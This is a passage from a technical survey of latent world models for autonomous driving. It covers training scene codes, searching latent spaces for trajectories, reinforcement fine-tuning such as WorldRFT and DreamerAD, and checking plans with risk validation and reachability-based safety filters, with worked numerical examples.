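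| Scene graph of the predicted scene only | 0.628 m | 0.476% |
| Both scene graphs, with a higher weight | 0.594 m | 0.387% |

Using the scene graph of the current scene as a target more than halved the collision rate. With four other weights for this target, the rate ranged from 0.258% to 0.342%, so the benefit is fairly consistent but its size is uncertain. Applying the target only to the predicted scene did not reduce collisions. That version came closest to the human driver's path but had more collisions than the best version, so a small position error does not show that a latent code contains what the planner needs to avoid a crash.

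A builder can also train the codes directly on costs or collisions. *WorldRFT* (2026) argues that learning to reconstruct scenes mixes perception with planning, and adds reinforcement learning to align the codes with the planning task. According to Zeng and Dong, its reward takes collisions into account and significantly reduces them compared with supervised learning alone. However, the code may keep information only about dangers that occurred in training. If no training collision involved a child running out from between parked cars, the loss does little to make the code represent the child.

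### Learning first from the simulator's own data

A simulator provides the exact position of every road user, including those hidden from the cameras. Researchers call this privileged information. *Think2Drive* (Li, Jia et al., 2024) uses it to train a latent world model and a policy in CARLA. The input is a bird's-eye image with 34 channels, so the encoder doesn't have to detect a pedestrian from a few camera pixels.

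*CaRL* (2025) describes an independent reimplementation that uses DreamerV3, a later method based on the recurrent state-space model, and chooses among 30 possible actions. In some training steps, it updates only the policy and the value network and blocks their training signal from reaching the world model, because errors in the value estimates could otherwise dominate what the world model learns.

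Think2Drive had to handle 39 new types of traffic event in the second version of the CARLA benchmark. The survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) reports that Think2Drive reached expert level after three days of training on a single graphics processor. The official routes are over 6 kilometres long and contain more than 50 events each, which makes individual failures hard to study. Li, Jia and colleagues therefore built a separate collection of 4,000 training routes and 390 test routes, each with one type of event and typically less than 200 metres long. These short routes help a builder see which events the policy handles badly, but the results apply to a planner with perfect perception.

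Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to cameras in *Raw2Drive*. They first train a world model and planner on privileged information, then train a second world model on camera images and align it with the first. The camera-based model therefore learns from codes that already represent the road users, so it relies less on reconstructing images to learn that they matter. Zeng and Dong credit this design with better generalization in closed-loop driving.

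Alignment cannot recover information that the cameras lack. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a van in 5% of the scenes that produce the same camera view. The privileged code contains a 1 when the pedestrian is there and a 0 otherwise, but the camera-based model receives the same input in both cases. If training minimizes squared error, the model's best output is 0.05. This is a useful warning if the planner uses it as a probability, but a planner trained only on zeros and ones may not respond to it.

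### Shaping the codes for planning

Two designs from 2026 give the planner predicted future codes and let the planning task influence how the network encodes the scene. DriveFuture predicts the scene code that a given trajectory would produce. Early in training, the planner receives a prediction that the network has corrected using the real future scene. The system gradually replaces the corrected code with the uncorrected prediction, because the real future scene isn't available on the road.

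The prediction requires a trajectory, which the planner has not yet found. DriveFuture therefore starts with a prediction that assumes constant acceleration. The planner generates its trajectory by diffusion, and later diffusion steps use the partly finished trajectory to update the prediction.

Hong and colleagues report a score of 55.5 on the difficult scenes of the NAVSIM benchmark, but with a separate scorer that selects among the generated trajectories. Without the scorer, future codes raised the score from 30.9 to 34.6. The collision component rose only from 81.8 to 82.3, while the component for staying on the drivable area rose from 72.6 to 78.8.

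The gain also depends on careful tuning. Hong and colleagues tried six alternative settings for the prediction horizon, the size of the future code and the timing of the switch to uncorrected predictions. Four scored below the 30.9 achieved without future codes. The team compared the settings on the same test scenes used for the final result, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high.

*ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) predicts scene codes one, two, three and four seconds ahead. Errors in the planned trajectory update the encoder, which encourages it to keep information that is useful for planning. These errors don't update the prediction network, which learns only from real future scenes.

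On the standard NAVSIM scenes, the complete world model raised the planning score from 88.9 to 89.6. An additional mechanism that directs the planner's attention along each candidate path brought it to 89.9. Training the network to predict future codes without giving them to the planner added only 0.1, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs. The researchers also compared four ways of training the complete system:

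| Training | Similarity of predicted and target codes | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| World model trained first, then frozen | 0.843 | 87.9 |
| Joint training, planning errors do not change the encoder | 0.838 | 88.6 |
| Planning errors change the encoder, planner receives no predictions | 0.769 | 89.6 |
| Planning errors change the encoder, planner receives predictions | 0.759 | 89.9 |

The systems with the most accurate predictions had the lowest planning scores. Each encoder creates its own codes, and some codes are easier to predict than others. For example, a code that omits every pedestrian may be very easy to predict. The comparison therefore doesn't show that inaccurate predictions help, but it does show that a builder shouldn't choose a latent space by its prediction error alone.

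ForeDrive's predictions are also limited as a safety check because they depend on the current scene and the car's motion but not on the candidate trajectory, so they cannot show how the outcomes of braking and accelerating would differ. In a version without the attention mechanism and the predictions of the car's own motion, changing the order of the four predicted scenes left the planning score at 89.4. This suggests that the planner used the scenes as general context and made little use of their timing.

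### Checking a finished latent space

A builder can test a trained latent space before using it in a planner:

1. **Small and distant road users.** Train a small network, called a probe, to locate pedestrians and cyclists from the codes while the encoder stays fixed. Report the share it misses by distance, visibility and lighting, because an average over all objects can hide failures on distant ones. A second probe on the original images helps to show whether the encoder lost the information or the camera never captured it.
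2. **Paired scenes.** Add a pedestrian to a scene and leave everything else unchanged. The code and the predicted cost should change clearly when the pedestrian is in the car's path, and much more than when a roadside tree changes colour.
3. **Memory.** Let a motorcycle disappear behind a van and apply the probe to codes predicted one, two and three seconds ahead. If the probe finds it only while it is visible, the model has forgotten it.
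4. **Effects of actions.** Roll out hard braking and acceleration from the same scene, using the same behaviour code. The predicted distance to the vehicle ahead should change by the amount that physics requires.
5. **Behaviour codes.** Keep the car's actions fixed and vary the behaviour code. The other drivers should behave differently, but the car should still follow its own steering and acceleration.
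6. **Emergency manoeuvres.** Encode recorded emergency stops and swerves, decode them and compare the braking force and sideways movement with the originals. Test manoeuvres that the training data did not contain.
7. **Use by the planner.** Change the part of the code that represents a danger and see whether the plan changes. Zeng and Dong describe a method that makes such changes automatically to find which parts of a code affect the car's controls.

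The last test is necessary because a probe can find a pedestrian in the latent code even if the planner doesn't use that information. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since a larger probe might succeed. The tests on paired scenes and on the planner's use of the code therefore come closest to measuring whether the car plans differently when someone is in its way, which is what matters on the road.

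## Searching for a trajectory in the latent space

While the car drives, the encoder, dynamics model and reward predictor of a latent-space planner stay fixed, and the planner uses them to search for a good plan about ten times a second. It can search over sequences of actions, from which the dynamics model predicts later scene codes, or over a manoeuvre code, which a decoder turns into actions. Both searches repeat the same steps:

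1. The encoder turns the latest observation into a code for the current scene.
2. The planner proposes hundreds or thousands of candidates, usually random draws around its best guess so far.
3. The dynamics model rolls each candidate forward from code to code, without drawing any images.
4. Small networks read the predicted codes and output a reward, a cost and sometimes an uncertainty. A value network may add the return expected after the last predicted step.
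5. The planner moves its guess toward the candidates with the best scores and goes back to step 2 for another round.
6. After a few rounds, the car executes the first action, and the search starts again from a new observation.

Short latent codes make a large search practical. For each decision in one robot task, *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna et al., 2021) runs five rounds of search, testing 1,000 action sequences per round with 20 five-step rollouts each. This takes 500,000 predictions, but each one only computes the next 32-number code from the current code and an action.

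Hafner and colleagues start every search with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each action, so that the search doesn't get stuck near an old plan. TD-MPC2, the latent planner on which MUARL builds, shifts its previous plan by one step and starts from there. It also adds candidates from a trained policy, as *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes. Starting from the old plan saves time in steady traffic. But if the van suddenly closes the gap, most candidates will resemble a plan that no longer works, and the policy's proposals become more important.

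TD-MPC2 predicts only a few steps and relies on value networks for the rest, so an overestimated value could make a bad plan look good. According to *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates as the training target.

### One round of the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps the best candidates and fits a new distribution to them. Suppose the merging car has to choose only one acceleration for the next few seconds. The planner first draws eight candidates from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 m/s².

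| Acceleration (m/s²) | Predicted return | Within safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 3 | Yes |
| −1.5 | 5 | Yes |
| −0.6 | 2 | No |
| 0.0 | 1 | No |
| 0.6 | 7 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 8 | Yes |
| 1.8 | 9 | Yes |
| 2.7 | 10 | No |

The planner rejects the candidates that break a limit, which Wilcox and colleagues do by giving them a large negative score. It then keeps the best three of the others, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, and calculates

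$$\mu=\frac{0.6+1.2+1.8}{3}=1.2,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{(-0.6)^2+0^2+0.6^2}{3}=0.24 .$$

The new standard deviation is 0.49, so most candidates in the next round will lie between 0.2 and 2.2 m/s². Without the safety limits, the best three would have been 1.2, 1.8 and 2.7, and the next round would have centred on 1.9. The limits therefore affect where the planner searches as well as which plan it finally accepts.

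A real planner does the same for every action at every step, with more candidates. Hafner and colleagues keep the best 10% of candidates, according to Okada, Kosaka and Taniguchi (2020) in *PlaNet of the Bayesians*. The distribution can narrow too early. In the example, braking at −1.5 m/s² to drop back behind the van is now 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the planner will almost certainly not sample it again in later rounds.

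### Weighted averaging and gradient descent

Model-predictive path integral control, the weighted averaging described earlier, uses every acceptable candidate. With $\kappa=1$, the accelerations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 m/s² receive 66%, 24% and 9% of the weight, so the new mean is 1.5 m/s² instead of 1.2. Okada and colleagues derive both methods from the same update rule, with different formulas for the weights.

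Both methods usually fit a single normal distribution, so they can average two good plans into a bad one. Hafner and colleagues' planner has the car execute the mean of the final distribution, which may not match any candidate it tested. Okada and colleagues instead use a mixture of normal distributions, so one can cover a plan that goes ahead of the van and another a plan that goes behind it. Du, Song and colleagues do the same for path integral control in their ELVIS planner, which they designed for long rollouts in which the future can branch.

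Gradient descent, the approach of *Dream-MPC*, needs fewer candidates. The planner calculates how the predicted score $J$ changes with each number in the plan and moves them all in the direction that improves it. For a manoeuvre code, the update is

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z J(z),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. One pass forward and one backward through the networks give the slope in all 32 directions of a 32-number code. But the search finds only the best plan near its starting point. It also gets little guidance where the score is almost flat, for example where a collision classifier is already certain that a plan will crash.

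Gradients can also lead the planner directly toward errors in the model, because they point toward higher predicted returns even where the predictions are wrong. It isn't clear that this makes gradient descent more dangerous than random sampling in practice, since the two overestimated returns about equally in the navigation test mentioned at the beginning.

### Why safety limits change

A planner that works with positions can require a gap of 2 metres. A latent-space planner can't apply this rule directly, because distances between codes are not distances on the road. If $J_D(z)$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small change in a manoeuvre code moves the decoded path by

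$$\Delta x\approx J_D(z)\,\Delta z .$$

Suppose one unit in one direction of the code shifts the path sideways by 3 metres, and one unit in another direction shifts it by 5 centimetres. If the planner limits the change in the code to 0.5, the path can move 1.5 metres in the first direction but only 2.5 centimetres in the second. The matrix also differs from code to code, so no single conversion factor solves the problem.

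Planners that use scene codes therefore often replace a limit on position with a classifier, a network that estimates from a code whether the scene breaks the limit. Its errors matter more in a search than in an ordinary test. Suppose 400 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe and the classifier misses 2% of them, so eight pass. If cutting in closely earns a high reward, all eight may be among the best 100, and the next round will draw more candidates like them. The share of unsafe plans can therefore grow from round to round, even though the classifier catches 98% of unsafe candidates at the start.

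The optimizer can also reach codes that the decoder was never trained on. Suppose the training codes have 32 numbers and follow a standard normal distribution. The squares of these numbers each average 1, so a typical code has a length of $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Fewer than one in 70 trillion random draws would have a length of 12 or more. A code that long would still decode to a smooth path, because a decoder trained on smooth driving tends to produce smooth curves from any input. The path could therefore look normal even though no recorded driving supports it.

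If gradient descent starts at a typical code and moves at right angles to it in steps of 0.2, the code reaches length 12 after only 53 steps. The predicted return may rise throughout, because the networks that score the code are extrapolating too.

### Keeping the search near the data

A prior penalty discourages unusual codes by subtracting $\lambda\|z\|^2/2$ from the score. Apart from a constant, $\|z\|^2/2$ is the negative logarithm of the code's probability density. It is 16 for a typical code and 72 for a code of length 12. If the longer code has a predicted return 20 points higher, $\lambda$ must be greater than about 0.36 for the typical code to score higher. A larger prediction error would require a larger $\lambda$, so this penalty has the same weakness as the uncertainty penalty in MPUR. The prior penalty also pulls the search toward the origin, where the density is highest but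 codes are rare, with fewer than one in 6,000 random codes shorter than 3. Penalizing only codes longer than usual avoids this pull.

A trust region is a hard limit, so a high predicted return can't compensate for leaving it. In the example, a maximum length of 7.3 would admit 99% of random codes. TD-MPC2 similarly restricts its scene codes by normalizing them into groups of non-negative numbers, with each group adding up to 1, so a code can't become arbitrarily long. But a code within the length limit can still be unlike those the decoder was trained on. A code of length 5.7 may lie between the codes for passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, where there were no recordings, and the decoder may produce a path through the middle.

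The trust region can instead surround the code of a recorded manoeuvre or the policy's proposal. This excludes most such gaps, but a small region around a gentle lane change won't contain an emergency swerve.

A learned safe set can follow the shape of the data more closely. A classifier learns which codes resemble those from successful trips, and the planner accepts only plans that end among them. This doesn't require the codes to follow a normal distribution. In LS3, for example, the codes also have 32 numbers, but training puts a weight of only one millionth on the term that pulls them toward a standard normal distribution, so their typical length need not be 5.7. However, the planner can exploit errors in the classifier.

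### Staying within reach of earlier successes

In LS3, a state belongs to the safe set if the robot has completed its task from there before, since it could then avoid danger by repeating what worked. The set grows as new attempts succeed. Every plan's last predicted code must lie in the safe set, and the estimated probability of breaking a limit must be at most 20% at each earlier step. Each accepted plan therefore includes a return to the safe set, but the robot doesn't have to carry it out because it replans after every action.

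A failed attempt may pass through states from which other attempts succeeded. To avoid labelling these states as unsafe, Wilcox and colleagues train the classifier $f_S$ toward

$$y_t=\max\big(\mathbb 1_{\text{success}}(s_t),\ \gamma_S f_S(z_{t+1})\big),$$

where the first term is 1 for a state from a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma_S=0.9$, a state from a failed attempt still has a target of 0.855 if the next state has a score of 0.95.

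The LS3 experiments used robot tasks, not road driving. In simulation, LS3 moved a point around an obstacle, guided a two-jointed arm past a forbidden zone and pushed three blocks without letting them fall off a table. The results table compares LS3 with a version without the safe set, using averages over all training attempts.

| Task | Success without safe set | Success with safe set | Violations without safe set | Violations with safe set |
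|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point | 81.8% | 98.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Guiding an arm | 73.6% | 87.0% | 24.7% | 10.2% |
| Pushing blocks | 36.6% | 64.8% | 12.2% | 10.7% |

The safe set clearly improved success in every task. It also reduced violations in the first two, but the difference in the third is within the measurement error. A method that learned from demonstrations and then by trial and error had a violation rate of only 3.3% when pushing blocks but completed the task in just 42.5% of attempts. The paper attributes the low violation rate to this method spending less time near dangerous states. LS3 also learned to route a cable with a real surgical robot, a task that the competing methods failed to learn.

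Several details of LS3 would cause problems in a car. In most tasks, LS3 starts each search by requiring a safe-set score of 0.8. If no candidate reaches it, the planner multiplies the requirement by 0.8 and tries again, so after three failures it accepts a score of 0.41. This means the planner can always return a plan, but it relaxes the requirement when the robot is furthest from its earlier successes. Setting the requirement too high hurt performance, because the planner exploited errors in the safe-set classifier. With 20 rollouts per plan, the lowest risk above zero that LS3 can estimate is 5%, so its estimates are far too coarse for a collision limit.

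LS3's tasks also start from nearly the same position each time, with a fixed goal and obstacles that don't move by themselves. On a slip road, success also depends on the van driver. The same gap may allow a safe merge one day and lead to a crash the next if the van accelerates. A safe set for driving would have to account for such differences, and training it would require examples of dangerous driving that a builder can collect only in simulation.

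### Separate penalties for cost and uncertainty

MUARL (model-based uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning) adds an explicit uncertainty estimate to latent search. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an extension of TD-MPC2. MUARL's dynamics model estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in a single pass, using the evidential approach described earlier.

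MUARL's planner uses path integral control and penalizes two things, predicted violations of the cost limit and uncertainty in the model. Each penalty has its own Lagrange multiplier, which changes as the system learns. In simplified form, a plan's score is

$$S=R-\lambda_c C-\lambda_u U,$$

where $R$ is the predicted return, $C$ the safety cost and $U$ the uncertainty. Suppose an unfamiliar route has a return of 10, a cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 4, while a familiar one has a return of 7, a cost of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda_c=2$ and $\lambda_u=0.5$, the unfamiliar route wins by 7.8 to 5.75. If uncertainty has been too high, $\lambda_u$ may rise to 2, and the familiar route then wins by 5 to 1.8. The penalty for cost stays the same, so the car becomes more careful about unfamiliar situations without also becoming more timid in familiar traffic.

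One test used a simulated car with unicycle dynamics, a simple model in which the vehicle moves in the direction it faces. The evidential estimates detected out-of-distribution states markedly better than stochastic ensembles and normalizing flows, a type of density model. Another test used navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. There, MUARL met the safety limits more often and had lower total costs than model-free methods and other model-based ones, while its task performance remained competitive. These results support combining evidential estimates with latent planning, but neither test took place in road traffic.

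Uncertainty estimates may also not work well on latent codes. Berger and colleagues note that ensemble disagreement has worked well in models that predict a robot's physical state directly, but in their tests on latent models, disagreement fell while the errors grew. An evidential estimate might do the same, although they didn't test one.

*Learning from World Feedback* reports that penalties for uncertainty in the dynamics model raised a planner's collision rate from 26% to 34%. If each rate comes from 200 runs, the sample size the paper gives for another comparison, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors and could partly be due to chance. But such a penalty could plausibly do harm, because a familiar route isn't necessarily safe. If most recordings show cars squeezing past obstacles, the model may be most certain about those manoeuvres. The paper instead uses signals tied more directly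 to danger, including the shortest distance measured by lidar and the time to collision. A planner with a penalty for uncertainty therefore still needs a separate limit on danger, like the one in MUARL.

### Searching during training

A builder can also optimize before the car drives, as in MPUR, but with imagined rollouts in the latent space. *SafeDreamer* (2023) can optimize either during driving or beforehand, in training. In the training version, the policy drives for 15 imagined steps from recorded observations and learns to increase the predicted reward, while an augmented Lagrangian restricts the predicted cost. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) also trains its policy with an augmented Lagrangian and latent predictions, using a near-zero cost limit of 0.1.

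A trained policy responds much faster than a search, and developers can test it thoroughly before it controls a car, but a new safety limit usually requires retraining. A policy that learned to exploit an error in the model will also repeat the mistake in every similar scene, whereas replanning may correct a search that exploited the same error.

Training can reduce this risk by giving doubtful rollouts less influence. *WIMLE*, by Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, weights each imagined transition by the model's confidence in it, so the policy still learns from uncertain predictions, but less than from reliable ones.

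### Comparing trajectories within a group

*WorldRFT* first trains a driving policy to imitate recorded drives, then improves it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO scores each trajectory relative to others for the same scene, so it doesn't need a value network.

For each scene, WorldRFT treats the policy's trajectory as the mean of a normal distribution, predicts the variance with a second network, and samples ten trajectories from the distribution. At each point, a trajectory gets a reward of −1 if the car's outline overlaps a nearby road user's and 0 otherwise. The method then subtracts the group's mean reward at that point and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of the ten trajectories collides at that point, the mean is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the colliding trajectory gets −3 and each of the others gets +0.33.

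A change early in a trajectory also moves all the later points, so the method gives each point the sum of the relative rewards from there to the end. If the trajectory is in collision at the last three of its six points, its first point gets −9 and its last point −3. The policy then becomes less likely to produce such a trajectory. A further penalty keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitation.

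Trajectories are compared only within a group, so if all ten collide at the same point, they have the same reward there and the policy learns nothing about how to avoid the crash. The reward is also the same for a gap of 10 centimetres as for a gap of 3 metres.

The researchers measured the result on nuScenes, the collection of recorded drives used in the scene-graph tests.

| Planner | Position error | Collision rate |
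|---|---|---|
| LAW, the baseline | 0.61 m | 0.30% |
| WorldRFT before reinforcement learning | 0.47 m | 0.15% |
| WorldRFT with supervised safety training | 0.48 m | 0.10% |
| WorldRFT with reinforcement learning | 0.48 m | 0.05% |

The paper highlights an 83% reduction in collisions compared with LAW, but more than half of that reduction came from changes to the encoder and planner before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then cut the remaining collision rate by two thirds, twice the reduction that supervised training achieved with the same safety objective. The final collision rate was 0.08% with groups of 5 trajectories and 0.07% with groups of 15, but such small differences may depend on only a few scenes. On NAVSIM, reinforcement learning raised the driving score from 87.0 to 87.8 and the collision component from 97.5 to 97.8.

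WorldRFT's world model helps shape the scene codes, but the reinforcement learning stage doesn't use it to predict each trajectory's consequences. The reward depends only on the geometric check for collisions.

### Training on imagined futures

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DreamerAD*, instead use a world model to simulate the consequences of each trajectory. They start from Epona, a model that generates driving video by diffusion in 100 steps per frame. At about 2 seconds per frame, simulating eight frames would take 16 seconds. They therefore retrain the model to match the combined result of two diffusion steps with one longer step. It then needs only one step and 0.03 seconds per frame, or 0.24 seconds for all eight. The trained policy achieved the same driving score with one step per frame as with 16.

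DreamerAD also samples trajectories differently from WorldRFT, which adds random changes to each half-second movement. If these changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, they alone produce random accelerations of about 2.8 m/s². DreamerAD avoids such jerky paths by using complete trajectories from a fixed library of 8,192. For each training scene, it selects 256 that end near the human driver's trajectory, within 10 metres lengthwise, 5 metres sideways and 20 degrees of heading. From these, it draws a group close to the policy's current proposal, which gives a trust region measured in metres and degrees rather than latent distance.

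A reward network reads the imagined codes and predicts separate scores for safety and driving performance at each half-second. DreamerAD combines them as

$$r=\sum_{i\in\text{safety}}w_i\log r_i+\log\sum_{j\in\text{task}}w_jr_j .$$

The safety scores cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The other scores include progress, comfort and time to collision. As a safety score approaches zero, its logarithm falls toward minus infinity, so good progress can't make up for an almost certain crash.

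Moderate risks are easier to offset. If a safety score with a weight of 1 falls from 0.99 to 0.90, a 10% higher task score, such as 0.88 instead of 0.80, compensates for it. The reward therefore strongly discourages crashes but doesn't set a maximum risk.

As in WorldRFT, the policy in DreamerAD learns from relative rewards, which are calculated by subtracting the mean reward of a scene's trajectories and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if four trajectories have rewards of −1.0, −1.2, −0.8 and −5.0, the last because of a predicted crash, the best has a relative reward of +0.69 and the crash −1.73. If another scene has four dangerous trajectories with rewards of −5.0, −5.2, −4.8 and −5.0, the least bad has +1.41, so the policy gets a stronger push toward it than toward the best safe trajectory in the first scene. To limit such effects, DreamerAD also trains the policy to stay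 close to human driving and to its earlier version.

The researchers compared several versions on the second edition of NAVSIM.

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Epona before reinforcement learning | 85.1 |
| DreamerAD without retraining for single diffusion steps | 86.4 |
| DreamerAD without step-by-step rewards | 87.0 |
| DreamerAD with WorldRFT's sampling | 86.6 |
| Complete DreamerAD | 87.7 |

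With WorldRFT's sampling, the score dropped 1.1 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to jerky trajectories that make the world model's predictions less realistic. Overall, training raised the collision component from 97.1 to 98.0 and the component for staying on the drivable area from 95.7 to 97.2, while progress fell from 88.6 to 87.8, which suggests that the policy became slightly more cautious. But the labels for the reward network came from NAVSIM's scoring simulator, so the policy trained on nearly the same criteria that the test measures, and part of the improvement may not carry over to other tests.

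Neither WorldRFT nor DreamerAD estimates epistemic uncertainty. WorldRFT predicts a wider target area when the car's destination is ambiguous, but the width doesn't show whether the scene is unlike the training data. DreamerAD avoids many unreliable predictions by staying near human trajectories, but its world model can still be wrong about an ordinary path in an unfamiliar scene. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) shows one way to add the missing estimate, which is to train an ensemble of latent world models and optimize the policy against the worst plausible one. The paper acknowledges, however, that a builder can rarely verify that the possibilities covered by the ensemble include the real world.

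## Checking a latent plan before the car follows it

A plan found by searching the latent space can score well and still drive the car into another vehicle. One way to check for this is to decode the plan into positions and speeds and calculate the collision risk from them. The other is to estimate, directly in the latent space, whether the car could still avoid an accident after its next action.

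### Decoding the plan and testing its risk

Reeves and Williams (2024), in *LaPlaSS*, combine a fast, rough planner with a slower and more accurate check. One variational autoencoder encodes the vehicle's state and another encodes its control inputs. In the latent space, a single matrix $K$ predicts the next state code:

$$z^x_{t+1}=K\begin{bmatrix}z^x_t\\ z^u_t\end{bmatrix}.$$

Because this prediction is linear, the planner can use convex optimization, which is fast and cannot get stuck at a plan that is only better than its neighbours. The drawback is that the linear model is approximate and ignores randomness, so every plan needs a check:

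1. The planner encodes the start, the goal and the limits on the vehicle, finds the best sequence of control codes, and decodes it into real control inputs.
2. A more accurate model, which includes randomness, simulates these inputs about 10,000 times.
3. The validator fits a normal distribution to the simulated states at each time step. The sequence of distributions shows where the vehicle may be.
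4. The validator calculates the probability of hitting each obstacle and adds these probabilities up.
5. If the total is within the limit, the method accepts the plan. Otherwise, it adds a constraint that keeps the next plan away from the riskiest point, and returns to step 1.

The loop ends when a plan passes or when no plan can satisfy all the constraints. Suppose the limit on collision probability is 1% and the first plan leaves 0.5 metres between the car and a parked lorry. If the car's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the probability of hitting the lorry is 4.8% and the plan fails. Adding a constraint that requires 0.7 metres of clearance would bring the probability just below 1%.

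Reeves and Williams compared LaPlaSS with an existing method that solves the full nonlinear problem in 100 trials with different starting conditions. LaPlaSS took about 11 seconds and five rounds on average, while the other method took over 120 seconds. LaPlaSS's plans had an average risk of 3.2%, compared with 2.3% for the other method, and their cost was 15% higher. Reeves and Williams describe this as a 10% loss in optimality and safety, but by these figures the risk was 39% higher. LaPlaSS would also need to be about a hundred times faster to replan ten times a second.

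A second test used more than ten hours of recorded flights by a small drone and no equations for its motion. The drone's state has six numbers and its control input four, but their latent codes have nine and seven. The larger latent space helps a linear model represent nonlinear motion. LaPlaSS produced a plan that avoided the obstacles and respected the drone's control limits, but the plan was not tested in flight.

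The bound limits the risk according to the learned model, so the recordings must cover the conditions in which the vehicle operates. If they contain no icy roads, none of the 10,000 simulations will show the car sliding on ice. The bound also assumes that obstacles have known, fixed shapes, but a van can move and close the gap.

The normal distributions can hide a rare but serious outcome. Suppose the car stays on course in 95% of simulations and slides 3 metres sideways in the other 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres within each group. If a wall starts 2.5 metres to the side, the true collision probability is 5%. A single normal distribution fitted to all the positions has a mean of 0.15 metres and a standard deviation of 0.66 metres, which gives a collision probability of 0.02%. Counting the simulations that hit the wall would avoid this error.

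The risk formula also treats the time steps as independent. This usually makes the estimate too high because the formula can count one collision several times, as the union bound does.

The source of the obstacle positions matters as much as the risk formula. If the check decodes them from the same latent code as the plan, a motorcycle that the encoder dropped is missing from both the plan and the check. Positions from a separate detector, such as one that uses lidar, can reveal that the planned path conflicts with the motorcycle.

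### The reachability value

The distance to an obstacle doesn't show whether an action is safe, because a fast car may be far away and already unable to stop. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, takes this into account. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the car always takes the best available action:

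$$V(z_t)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{s\ge t}\ \ell(z_s).$$

The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest later one. The car can no longer change the present margin, so its choice affects only the later ones, and the best action is the one that leads to the next state with the highest value. This gives

$$V(z_t)=\min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_{a}V(z_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

A negative value means that the car will fail whatever it does. The value depends only on the worst moment, so good progress can't make up for one bad moment the way it can in an ordinary return.

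For example, a car drives at 12 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 21 metres ahead. It can brake at 4 m/s², so braking to a stop takes three one-second steps. The margin is the gap minus a required clearance of 2 metres.

| Time | Speed | Gap | Margin | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m/s | 21 m | 19 m | 1 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s | 11 m | 9 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 4 m/s | 5 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| 3 s | 0 m/s | 3 m | 1 m | 1 m |

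The calculation starts at the bottom of the table and works up. The stopped car's margin and value are both 1 metre. One second earlier, the value is the smaller of 3 and 1, which is 1, and the same comparison gives 1 in every row above.

Now suppose the planner wants to keep its speed for one more second. The gap would shrink to 9 metres, leaving an apparently comfortable margin of 7 metres. But the car then needs 18 metres to stop, so the value is 9 − 18 − 2 = −11 metres and a crash is unavoidable. A safety filter prevents this by checking the value of the predicted next state:

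$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{the planner's action} & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1})>\delta,\\ \text{the safety policy's action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The safety policy always takes the action with the highest value, which here is to brake. With a threshold $\delta$ of 0.5 metres, the filter brakes at once. If the gap had been 40 metres, another second at full speed would have left a value of 8 metres, and the filter would not have intervened. The filter requires only that the car can still escape after the next action, not that the rest of the plan is safe.

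### Reachability in a latent space

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) apply this method to the codes of a world model. A classifier trained on labelled failures supplies the margin, and the world model predicts the next code. One of their codes has 544 numbers, far too many for the usual calculation on a grid of states, so they learn the value and the safety policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

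Reinforcement learning needs a discounted version of the equation to converge reliably:

$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_a V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

The discount can make a dangerous state look safe. If the braking car starts 19 metres from the obstacle, it ends up 1 metre too close, so the true value is −1. With $\gamma=0.85$, the discounted value is +2.9, because large margins early in the manoeuvre outweigh the later failure. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the discounted value is very close to −1. Seo and colleagues raise $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training in their robot-arm experiments.

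### Treating unreliable predictions as failures

A latent filter inherits the world model's errors. If the model predicts that a car driving into an obstacle will reappear somewhere safe, the value of that action will be high. Seo and colleagues designed UNISafe (uncertainty-aware imagination for safety filtering) to prevent this. It replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

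where $u$ is the ensemble disagreement described earlier, $\epsilon$ is a threshold set by conformal prediction and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. With $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, a predicted scene with a margin of 2 and a disagreement of 0.8 gets a new margin of −0.3, so the filter treats it as a failure. Since the value also covers later states, the filter turns the car away before an unreliable prediction becomes unavoidable. A simple alarm would respond only once the disagreement was already high.

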